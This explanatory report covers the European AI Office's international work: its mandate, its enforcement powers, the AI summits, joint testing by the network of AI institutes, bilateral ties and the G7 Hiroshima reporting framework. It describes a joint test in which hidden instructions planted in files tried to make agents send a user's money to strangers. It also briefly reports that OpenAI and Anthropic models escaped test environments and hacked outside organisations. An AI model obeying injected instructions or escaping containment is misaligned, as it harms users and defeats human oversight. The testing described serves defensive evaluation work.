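# The European AI Office in international AI diplomacy: summits, the G7 Hiroshima process and ties with other governments

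## What the AI Office may do abroad

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. The Office is a directorate in the Commission's department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). Most of its work concerns the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its international task is to help the Commission cooperate on AI with other governments and international organisations. Its formal role there is modest, since it does not make EU foreign policy and more senior people speak for the EU at the highest levels. Its influence abroad comes mostly from its powers as a regulator.

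### The founding decision

The Commission set up the Office on 24 January 2024, some months before the AI Act became law, so that preparations could start early. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office within DG CONNECT's administrative structure and makes it follow the department's annual management plan. Its officials come from the department's own staff. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding programme, pays for its other staff and its operations. Despite its name, the Office is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's financial rules, according to a footnote in the decision. It is also not a separate agency like ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

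Article 7 deals with international cooperation in a single paragraph. The Office "shall contribute to international cooperation on AI by the Commission" with countries outside the EU and with international organisations, in particular by:

- advocating responsible stewardship of AI and promoting the EU's approach to trustworthy AI;
- contributing to cooperation between countries on AI regulation and governance;
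- contributing to the implementation of international agreements on AI rules, which includes support for member states.

Under the decision, the Office can "contribute" to international cooperation, but the cooperation itself is the Commission's. The first task allows officials to make the case for EU rules in foreign capitals and at conferences. The second is broad enough to cover a regular dialogue with a foreign ministry or a place in a technical working group. The third begins only after someone else has concluded an agreement. The words "in particular" allow for other activities, but the decision contains no power to negotiate or conclude a treaty. The Commission's *European AI Office* page describes a slightly broader role, in which the Office supports the "development" of international agreements as well as their implementation.

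The Commission also placed international work among the Office's "additional tasks", behind its work on the AI Act. Under Article 2(2)(a), the Office contributes to the EU's approach to international AI initiatives "in coordination with Member States and in line with Union positions and policies". When its officials meet foreign governments, they therefore present positions that others have agreed and have no mandate to set new ones.

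The decision opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the Commission gave its reasons. Recitals create no powers, though lawyers use them to interpret the articles. In recital 4, the Commission wrote that it wanted to help put international rules into practice, and gave as examples the G7's October 2023 code of conduct and guiding principles for developers of advanced AI. The G7 work was thus part of the plan from the beginning. In recital 5, the Commission wrote that the new structure should "have a global vocation". This broad phrase comes at the end of a sentence about monitoring, investigations, testing and enforcement, and none of the articles repeat it.

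Under Recital 7, the Office's creation does not affect the functions of other Commission departments, or the foreign and security policy functions of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. The trade department, for instance, still handles trade negotiations, even when AI rules come up.

### Who speaks for the EU

Who speaks for the Commission abroad depends on rank. At leaders' meetings it is the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, as at the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Below her, political commitments come from Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, who has been the commissioner in charge of digital policy since December 2024. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance,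 and said that talks were under way in forums such as the G7. An official of the Office could repeat such a promise, but could hardly have made it first. Virkkunen also has a diplomatic adviser who works more closely with her than the Office does. The European Commission lists Xavier Coget in that role in her cabinet, the small team that works for her directly.

At the next level, the civil service, Roberto Viola has been director-general of DG CONNECT since 2015. He was still speaking in that role on 1 October 2026, in *Tlc*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor. Lucilla Sioli, previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, took over the AI Office in June 2024 (Agence Europe, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office*, 2024) and was still its director in early 2026. In an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy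 with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, she included international engagement among the Office's responsibilities and mentioned technology for the Global South in particular.

Sioli has an adviser for international affairs to manage global cooperation, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. Juha Heikkilä has long been a familiar figure in this work. The OECD's profile *Juha Heikkilä*, online in October 2025, describes him as the department's adviser for AI, who develops the international side of the EU's strategy in bilateral and multilateral talks.

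Member states work through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where their representatives coordinate how they apply the AI Act and advise on AI policy, including international partnerships. The Office provides the Board's secretariat. International partnerships do not seem to take up much of the Board's time, judging by the topics listed in the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (18 November 2026). Members discussed AI capabilities, incidents, innovation measures and national implementation. They also heard from Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom the Commission appointed Special Envoy for Industrial AI in June 2026. Despite his diplomatic title, his job is to get European industry to use AI.

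### Units and staff

The Office has six units, none of which deals only with foreign relations. Apart from the adviser, the international element is clearest in the AI for Societal Good unit. Its projects abroad include work on weather modelling, cancer diagnosis and digital models for reconstruction (EUbusiness, *EU’s new AI Office to act as global standard-setter in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Three other units cover research and robotics, innovation policy, and health and life science. The Regulation and Compliance unit coordinates enforcement, and the AI Safety unit studies the risks of the most capable models and how to test them.

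The AI Safety unit is the natural counterpart of the government institutes that test advanced AI models in other countries. For about a year and a half, those institutes had no permanent head of AI safety to deal with in Brussels. The post stood empty from June 2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported the appointment in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The Office also lacked a lead scientific adviser until the summer of 2026, when it appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

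Published staff numbers differ slightly. The most detailed come from a Commission official cited on 30 July 2026 in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), who counted 145 people in the whole Office, with 38 in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance. Two days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff and over 40 in AI Safety, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández, by June 2026). The Commission's website still listed "more than 125" in May 2026.

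McNeil (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* on 31 July 2026 that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office. According to Soares, however, these posts were only proposed and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis likewise wrote in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* that about 40 posts would be added during 2027. The smaller staffing figures are therefore a better guide to what the Office can do now. Travel and joint testing with foreign institutes probably take time from the same few dozen specialists needed for enforcement.

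### How the AI Act reaches foreign companies

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The EU can enforce it without a foreign court because, as McNeil noted of companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, it can fine them or cut off their access to the European market. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so supervising them is an international activity even when no diplomats are involved.

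The law has come into effect in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Eight bans on harmful practices begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments known as the "AI omnibus" enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
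| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect |
| 2027–2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems apply, after a postponement |

Since August 2025 every provider of a general-purpose model has had to document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also address dangers of large-scale harm. The European Commission says these include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

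For the first year the Office could only talk to companies about these duties. It now has three main powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists in order of severity. Under Article 91 it can require documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises a formal alert, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and demand access, including to source code. Under Article 93 it can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, take the model off the market. The Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

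The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office investigates and, under its founding decision, helps prepare the Commission's decisions, so in effect it can propose a fine. This matters for diplomacy because the commissioners who would approve a penalty against a foreign company also have to deal with that company's government.

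The EU Code of Practice of 2025 is a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the duties. A company that declines to sign has the same legal duties as one that signs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares. Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Christoph explains that the Commission, in its guidelines, promised signatories more trust and told the others to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The code also has a slight international element, since the founding decision obliges the Office to take "international approaches" into account when it facilitates such codes.

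The AI omnibus of 2026 relaxed parts of the Act but left the duties for general-purpose models and their enforcement date in place. Its main delay is to the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications. The amendments also expanded the Office's role by making it the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). National authorities keep some areas, including law enforcement, border management and financial institutions (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A foreign company that sells a chatbot based on its own model therefore has one main supervisor under the Act instead of possibly many.

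The extent of the Office's powers is already disputed. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American AI platform. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. By October the Office was looking into both companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, since it generally exempts testing before a model's release. If they are right, the Office's powers are weakest during testing, when a new model's capabilities first become apparent. On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI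 and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### A regulator among testing institutes

Most of the Office's foreign counterparts on AI safety are government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test advanced models and advise their governments. They generally depend on companies to give them access voluntarily, as the Office largely did until August 2026. That spring, Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to deal with Anthropic's powerful Mythos model. Anthropic had by then offered access to ENISA, though it was not obliged to. Virkkunen replied that from August requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory", as Pisonero Hernández reported.

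At a United Nations event in 2024, recorded in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, Heikkilä pointed out that the Office has a much broader scope than an institute because it also handles research, innovation, deployment and international engagement. Officials who compare testing methods with a foreign institute work for a body that also funds European AI and may one day propose a fine against companies from that institute's country. This gives partners a reason to take the Office seriously, and perhaps also to be careful about what they share with it.

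The EU belongs to the international network of AI institutes, whose members are developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. Christoph suggests that foreign regulators could build on the information about models that the Office's legal demands produce, if it is useful and in a form they can use. Christoph also warns that the demands could instead produce paperwork that satisfies the law but contains little information about safety.

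## AI summits and cooperation between AI institutes

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, before the AI Office existed. Twenty-eight governments and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. The UK Government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023) reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak welcomed the EU's support when he met von der Leyen at Bletchley Park.

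Von der Leyen spoke for the EU. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety* (2023), she proposed four "pillars" for managing the risks of very complex AI systems:

- independent scientists with the money and computing power to evaluate these systems;
- internationally accepted procedures and standards for safety testing;
- a standard practice of reporting and following up every significant incident;
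- an international system of alerts, fed by "trusted flaggers".

She then described the Office that EU lawmakers were discussing. She said it could oversee the most advanced models, contribute to testing standards, act on alerts and enforce common rules in all member states. It should also have "a global vocation", a phrase that later appeared in the founding decision. It should be open to working with similar bodies, including the new British and American AI safety institutes. Von der Leyen also said that public authorities needed powers to intervene when self-regulation failed. The new institutes did not have such powers.

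At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety science, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In the annex, they announced a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and said they might share information about models, monitor harms and incidents, and create evaluations together. None of this was binding. Computer Weekly reported that 27 countries and the EU also agreed to set red lines on AI risk.

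In the Seoul declaration, which the UK Government published, the signatories supported AI safety institutes and other institutions, "including supervisory bodies". This wording left room for a regulator like the AI Office. The Atlantic Council also grouped the Office, with its safety unit, with the new institutes in the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore. However, the EU rather than the Office was the party to the Seoul documents, and the Office was only four months old at the time.

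France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. Von der Leyen again spoke for the EU, but mostly about investment. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that the earlier summits had laid the groundwork for safety and that it was time to act. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion for AI in Europe, and she announced that a new initiative, InvestAI, would add €50 billion. She also promised "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models, and compared them to CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva. She defended the AI Act for replacing 27 sets of national safety rules with one, but added that the EU had to cut red tape.

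US Vice President JD Vance went much further at the same summit and attacked AI regulation. The US and the UK did not sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, though many EU member states did, as Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted in *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief from Oxford. They also counted new AI safety institutes in China, India, France and Chile. The AI Office therefore gained potential partners at a summit where safety received less political attention than before. On the technical side, the EU contributed to a joint test of AI models, described below. The OECD opened its reporting framework for the Hiroshima code around the same time.

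India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The first summit had "safety" in its title, which later summits replaced with "action" and then "impact". The US standards agency NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the AI institutes would continue their discussions in New Delhi, and that the American institute would advocate for US interests there.

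### The Network and its first tests

The network that governments promised in Seoul held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The AI Office does the technical work for the EU. France also has its own seat, but Germany and Italy, which signed the statement of intent in Seoul, are not members, so presumably only the EU represents them.

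The meeting had three tracks, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). Members discussed the risks of AI-generated content, including child sexual abuse material, in the first track. The second was about testing models together. For the third, on risk assessment, the AI Office and the UK coordinated a joint statement for the whole Network to endorse. It called for assessments that:

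- produce findings people can act on;
- are transparent and reproducible;
- cover a comprehensive range of risks;
- involve many stakeholders;
- continue as models and methods change.

This is probably the clearest example of the Office helping to write a common international position, although a technical one.

The institutes had prepared a first joint test for the meeting. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a "proof-of-concept" on one model to find out how countries could test together. A second test, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and the EU took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department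 of Industry, Science and Resources.

### The July 2025 test of AI agents

The third test was the largest, and the AI Office had a bigger part in it. It covered AI agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Participants came from every member except the US, and were more interested in how to test agents than in which model did best. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

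For the first strand, the institutes prepared about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In the first, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file or another source contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the task and ignored the instruction. In the third, the request was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contained a password.

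UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the larger of two agents, a closed model, passed only about 57% of the tasks in its best language, and a smaller open model only about 35%. In the previous test, which used ordinary conversations, the highest pass rates were around 99%. The institute warns that the two tests used different models and topics, but thinks agents may be harder to make safe.

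The agents were slightly safer in English overall, though not for every model or type of task. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian institute, which analysed the Farsi results, doubted that this showed greater caution. The agents often failed to operate the translated tools, so they could not complete the harmful action either. The institute expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

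Two other models also judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Their verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. UK AISI concluded that such models cannot yet reliably replace human reviewers.

The AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests with the UK and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They gave two open models, labelled E and F, hacking exercises from two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 generally easier tasks). Each model tried every task ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per attempt. The three teams then changed one setting at a time to see whether it affected the results.

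Most settings made little difference. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Model E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, while Model F gave up in about 40% of its failures. Model F also tried to call tools that did not exist in a third of its attempts. Model E rarely did this, but the tools it made up had names such as "boring" and "person in charge".

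The exercise also revealed problems with the tests themselves. On Intercode, faults in the simulated computer, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. These tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look weaker than they were. Seah and colleagues recommend three precautions:

- try out different settings for each model on a few tasks before the full test;
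- set the token limit high enough that a higher one would not help;
- check that every task can actually be completed.

The first recommendation concerns temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more or less random. Higher values hurt one of the models, but the report is inconsistent about which one. It is Model E in the statistical analysis and Model F in the summary of findings. The results also cover only two models and have wide margins of error, so they are more useful for designing tests than for judging AI models in general.

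The exercise gave the AI Office useful practice. Thurnherr and colleagues had written in March 2025 that the Office had not yet carried out any technical evaluations, while the British institute had evaluated 16 models. The Office can now evaluate models for enforcement, and a company facing a fine could well challenge a result that depended on a poorly chosen setting or a missing file.

### A new name and a first guide

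Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They confirmed the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year.

According to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the group's new name reflects its long-term priorities and the need for measurement to keep pace with AI. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the aim was trust, which the government considers necessary for people to adopt the technology. The new name can also easily be read as a sign of a narrower mission, and perhaps as a concession to Washington.

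Some evidence suggests that the Network's mission has narrowed. Governments also discussed monitoring harms and incidents in Seoul in 2024, and child sexual abuse material in San Francisco. The Network's later publications are mostly about how to run evaluations. NIST says the American institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and does not mention safety.

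However, the Network had begun to focus on methods before it changed its name. Its July 2025 test already prioritised methods over results, and the tasks still concerned fraud, data leaks and hacking. The new name therefore describes the existing work fairly well. It may also make it easier for members to forget the parts of the 2024 plan that went beyond measurement.

In February 2026 the Network published a list of practices and open questions for automated evaluations. Its first best-practice guide was complete by the time members met in Seoul in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is mainly for outside organisations that test models. It covers how to:

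- define what an evaluation should find out and choose suitable benchmarks;
- keep settings and scoring comparable;
- draw out a model's full abilities, so that the test does not underestimate it;
- keep logs and find errors.

The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes published papers on related questions. The Canadian paper, for example, recommends being as open as possible about evaluations while keeping dangerous details about biological or cyber risks secret. The Network plans to work on further guidance next, especially for AI agents.

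### Ties with individual governments

The EU also works with some members of the Network separately. These ties range from signed arrangements to promises of future cooperation:

| Partner | Signed | Still a statement of intent |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No AI arrangement known | – |
| Singapore | Arrangement on AI safety, November 2024 | Further work to implement it |
| Canada | Memorandum on AI, by December 2025 | Closer ties between the AI Office and the Canadian institute |
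| South Korea | No AI arrangement known | Cooperation arrangement, which leaders agreed in June 2026 to conclude |

The British institute is in many ways the Office's closest counterpart. Thurnherr and colleagues sorted the two bodies' possible work into four levels of cooperation. The two bodies could work as one team on standards, summit preparations and some joint tests, and could also pay for researchers to move between them. They could divide up other evaluations, starting with a memorandum of understanding. They could keep each other informed about risks and incidents, and would work separately on matters involving company secrets or national security. Some distance is sensible because the British institute handles confidential information from companies and the Office is a regulator.

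A few of these ideas have partly come true. The two bodies tested agents together four months after the brief appeared, and both belong to the Network that produced the 2026 guide. They do not seem to have signed the memorandum. Niestadt (2026), in *EU-UK digital cooperation*, a research note for the European Parliament, writes that they collaborate on AI safety and security but mentions no signed arrangement between them. Brexit alone does not explain this, because DG CONNECT has a signed arrangement on online platforms with Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

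Other institutes have signed such documents with each other. Australia and Canada did so in March 2026 (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, 2026). The British institute agreed in May to share information on advanced models with its Australian counterpart (UK Government, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*), and *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026) reported another memorandum in July. Germany issued a joint statement on AI security with the UK and plans its own national AI safety body (Government Technology, *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*). Member states can thus build ties with the British institute without the AI Office.

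The EU's most specific arrangement is with Singapore. Roberto Viola signed it as director-general of DG CONNECT, so the commitment came from the department and not from the AI Office alone. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024) names the Office as a participant and lists six areas of work:

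- exchange of information;
- joint testing of general-purpose AI models;
- tools and benchmarks;
- standards;
- safety research;
- new trends in AI.

A year later, the two sides were still reaffirming their "willingness to implement" the arrangement in the *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting of the European Union* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. They also wanted to keep exploring exchanges on evaluating language models, but did not mention any joint test under the arrangement. Their known joint testing has taken place through the Network.

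The memorandum signed with Canada covers AI standards, regulation, skills and adoption, according to EUbusiness' *EU strengthens Canada digital partnership*. Virkkunen co-chaired the December 2025 meeting at which the EU and Canada discussed it. Cooperation on safety is less advanced. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) says the two sides intend to deepen ties between the AI Office and the Canadian institute, with "the possibility" of more detailed plans for joint research later.

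At a meeting in Seoul in November 2025, which Virkkunen also co-chaired, South Korea and the EU promised to work on evaluating AI safety, according to the European Commission's *EU and the Republic of Korea reinforce tech and digital cooperation*. They would also explore whether each could accept the other's checks that AI products meet the rules. Canada and the EU plan exploratory talks on the same idea, which could spare exporters a second round of checks.

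The next step with South Korea came in June 2026, when von der Leyen, European Council President António Costa and South Korean President Lee Jae Myung met in Brussels and agreed to conclude a Cooperation Arrangement on AI, according to the EEAS's *Joint Statement following the 11th European Union* (2026). The leaders mentioned innovation, safety, human rights and malicious use, but did not say what the AI Office would do. The EU and South Korea do not appear to have signed the arrangement as of early December 2026.

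## The G7 Hiroshima code, its reporting framework and ties with Japan

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023 and used the Hiroshima summit that May to start talks on generative AI. Reuters listed the EU, which takes part in the G7 alongside the seven member countries, among those that began this "Hiroshima AI Process". The AI Office did not exist yet, so it had no part in the drafting. The G7 published the results as joint texts, so they do not show which passages the EU wanted.

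On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders agreed two voluntary texts for organisations that develop advanced AI. The guiding principles briefly state eleven things these organisations should do, and the Hiroshima code turns them into eleven more detailed actions. In December the G7's digital ministers endorsed both texts as part of a wider framework, which also included principles for everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the framework as the first AI policy package that the G7's leaders agreed.

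The G7 members had very different plans for AI law, and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* accommodates all of them. Under the code, jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to the actions, and companies should follow it while governments work on more lasting rules. The EU could therefore support the voluntary code and still finish the binding AI Act. The Commission later cited the code in its decision founding the AI Office.

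### The eleven actions

The actions cover five broad subjects:

- Risks (actions 1 and 2): test systems before release, with outside testers as well as staff, and reduce the risks. After release, keep looking for flaws, incidents and misuse, for example by rewarding people who report them.
- Openness (3 to 5): publish a report on the abilities, limits and test results of every significant new system. Share information about risks and incidents with companies, governments and researchers. Disclose policies for managing risk, and train staff in them.
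- Security and labelling (6 and 7): guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders. Mark AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
- Research and public benefit (8 to 10): prioritise research on safety and social risks. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education. Contribute to international technical standards.
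- Data (11): manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 is the most detailed. Developers should consider whether a system could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or interfere with critical infrastructure. They should also consider the risk of models copying themselves or training other models, and of an event setting off a chain reaction that affects a whole city. Many of these risks resemble the "systemic risks" in the AI Act, although the G7 also included everyday harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

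Action 4, on incidents, is much looser. Companies should share information with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate". The G7 did not define an incident, name an authority or set a deadline.

### From a pilot to a public questionnaire

The G7 promised in the code to develop tools for monitoring how companies apply it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, it gave this job to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), the OECD tested a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September with 20 organisations from ten countries, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. Afterwards the OECD was to compare the draft with existing frameworks, so that companies would not have to report the same things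 twice, and to build an online form.

The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution in Washington, count 39 questions in seven sections:

1. how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
2. how it manages them and keeps information secure;
3. what it publishes about its systems;
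4. how it governs itself and handles incidents;
5. how it labels AI-generated content;
6. what safety research it does or funds;
7. how it tries to benefit society.

Most questions were open, with no limit on length. An organisation could write about one model, about the whole company or about both.

Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI can take part in the reporting framework if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that follows the OECD's AI recommendation. The OECD publishes their answers in full and "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them. Listing an organisation does not mean that the OECD endorses it or certifies that it follows the code. Organisations must leave out confidential information, so the most sensitive test results are unlikely to appear.

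Nineteen organisations filed reports in the first round in April 2025, as the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The total had reached 25 by the end of the year and was still 25 in May 2026. By 30 November 2026, after the launch of a new version, the OECD listed 60 reports from 44 organisations, 16 of which had filed under both versions.

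The list does not include Meta, Elon Musk's AI company or any organisation from China. Neither Meta nor Musk's company fully signed the EU Code of Practice, so the voluntary reports do little to fill the gaps in the EU's voluntary scheme.

### What the first reports contained

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of the first reports in September 2025. The OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Large technology firms were generally further along than others.

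Companies often mentioned EU legislation as an influence on how they manage AI, which was the most interesting finding for the EU. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, connected this influence with companies' tendency to follow EU rules outside Europe as well. The reports also varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure.

Bogen and colleagues reached a less favourable view after reading 24 reports, surveying 110 people and interviewing some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies often failed to separate what they already did from what they planned, and they described safety tests without giving error rates or scores. Some of the largest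 developers, which could have given the most detail, mainly pointed to documents they had already published.

Bogen and colleagues also found that filling in the questionnaire helped some companies find gaps in their policies and settle who was responsible for what, and that business customers could use the reports to choose a supplier. However, about half of the survey's respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop it had filed a report.

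### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a G7 ministerial meeting. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI can each focus on the questions relevant to them. The form is simpler for small companies and has new questions about AI agents. These changes address some of the complaints about comparability, but the OECD still does not check the answers.

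More than 50 organisations promised to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). One was the French developer Mistral AI, which had signed the EU Code of Practice but had no report on the list at the end of November. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counted 31 reports submitted between June and September, and four more appeared in November. French organisations submitted ten of these 35 after submitting none in 2025, perhaps because France held the G7 presidency in 2026. The OECD will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis.

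The tick-boxes make it easier to count practices across organisations. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, 26 of the 31 organisations said they build or deploy agents, and 20 of those reported specific ways to identify the risks of agents. Only eight described looking at the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. In the Network's July 2025 test, hidden instructions reached agents through such data. The figures still depend on what organisations chose to report about themselves.

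### Anthropic under both codes

Anthropic has filed two Hiroshima reports and signed the EU Code of Practice, so it is a useful example of how the two differ. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives one-sentence answers on how Anthropic classifies risks, tests its models and responds to incidents, and refers readers to the company's online Transparency Hub. The company answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, and mentioned an agreement to share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

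The answers have some substance, since the Hub describes Anthropic's policies at some length. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page lists the Hiroshima code next to the company's own safety policy. But the report itself adds little, and a company can change a web page after the OECD has published the link. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer in the report itself, even if they have to copy and paste. Anthropic's second report appeared on 2 October 2026.

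In addition to a description, the EU Code of Practice requires each signatory to have a "Safety and Security Framework" for managing systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), this framework must show who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The signatory must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

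| | Hiroshima reporting framework | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Describe how the company identifies and tests for risks | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and assign responsibility for them |
| Incidents | Describe whether and how the company shares information | Report serious incidents to the AI Office |
| Outside checks | None | The Office can demand documents and evaluate the model |
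| After a poor answer | The OECD publishes it unchanged | The Office can ask for more or require changes, and the Commission can impose a fine |

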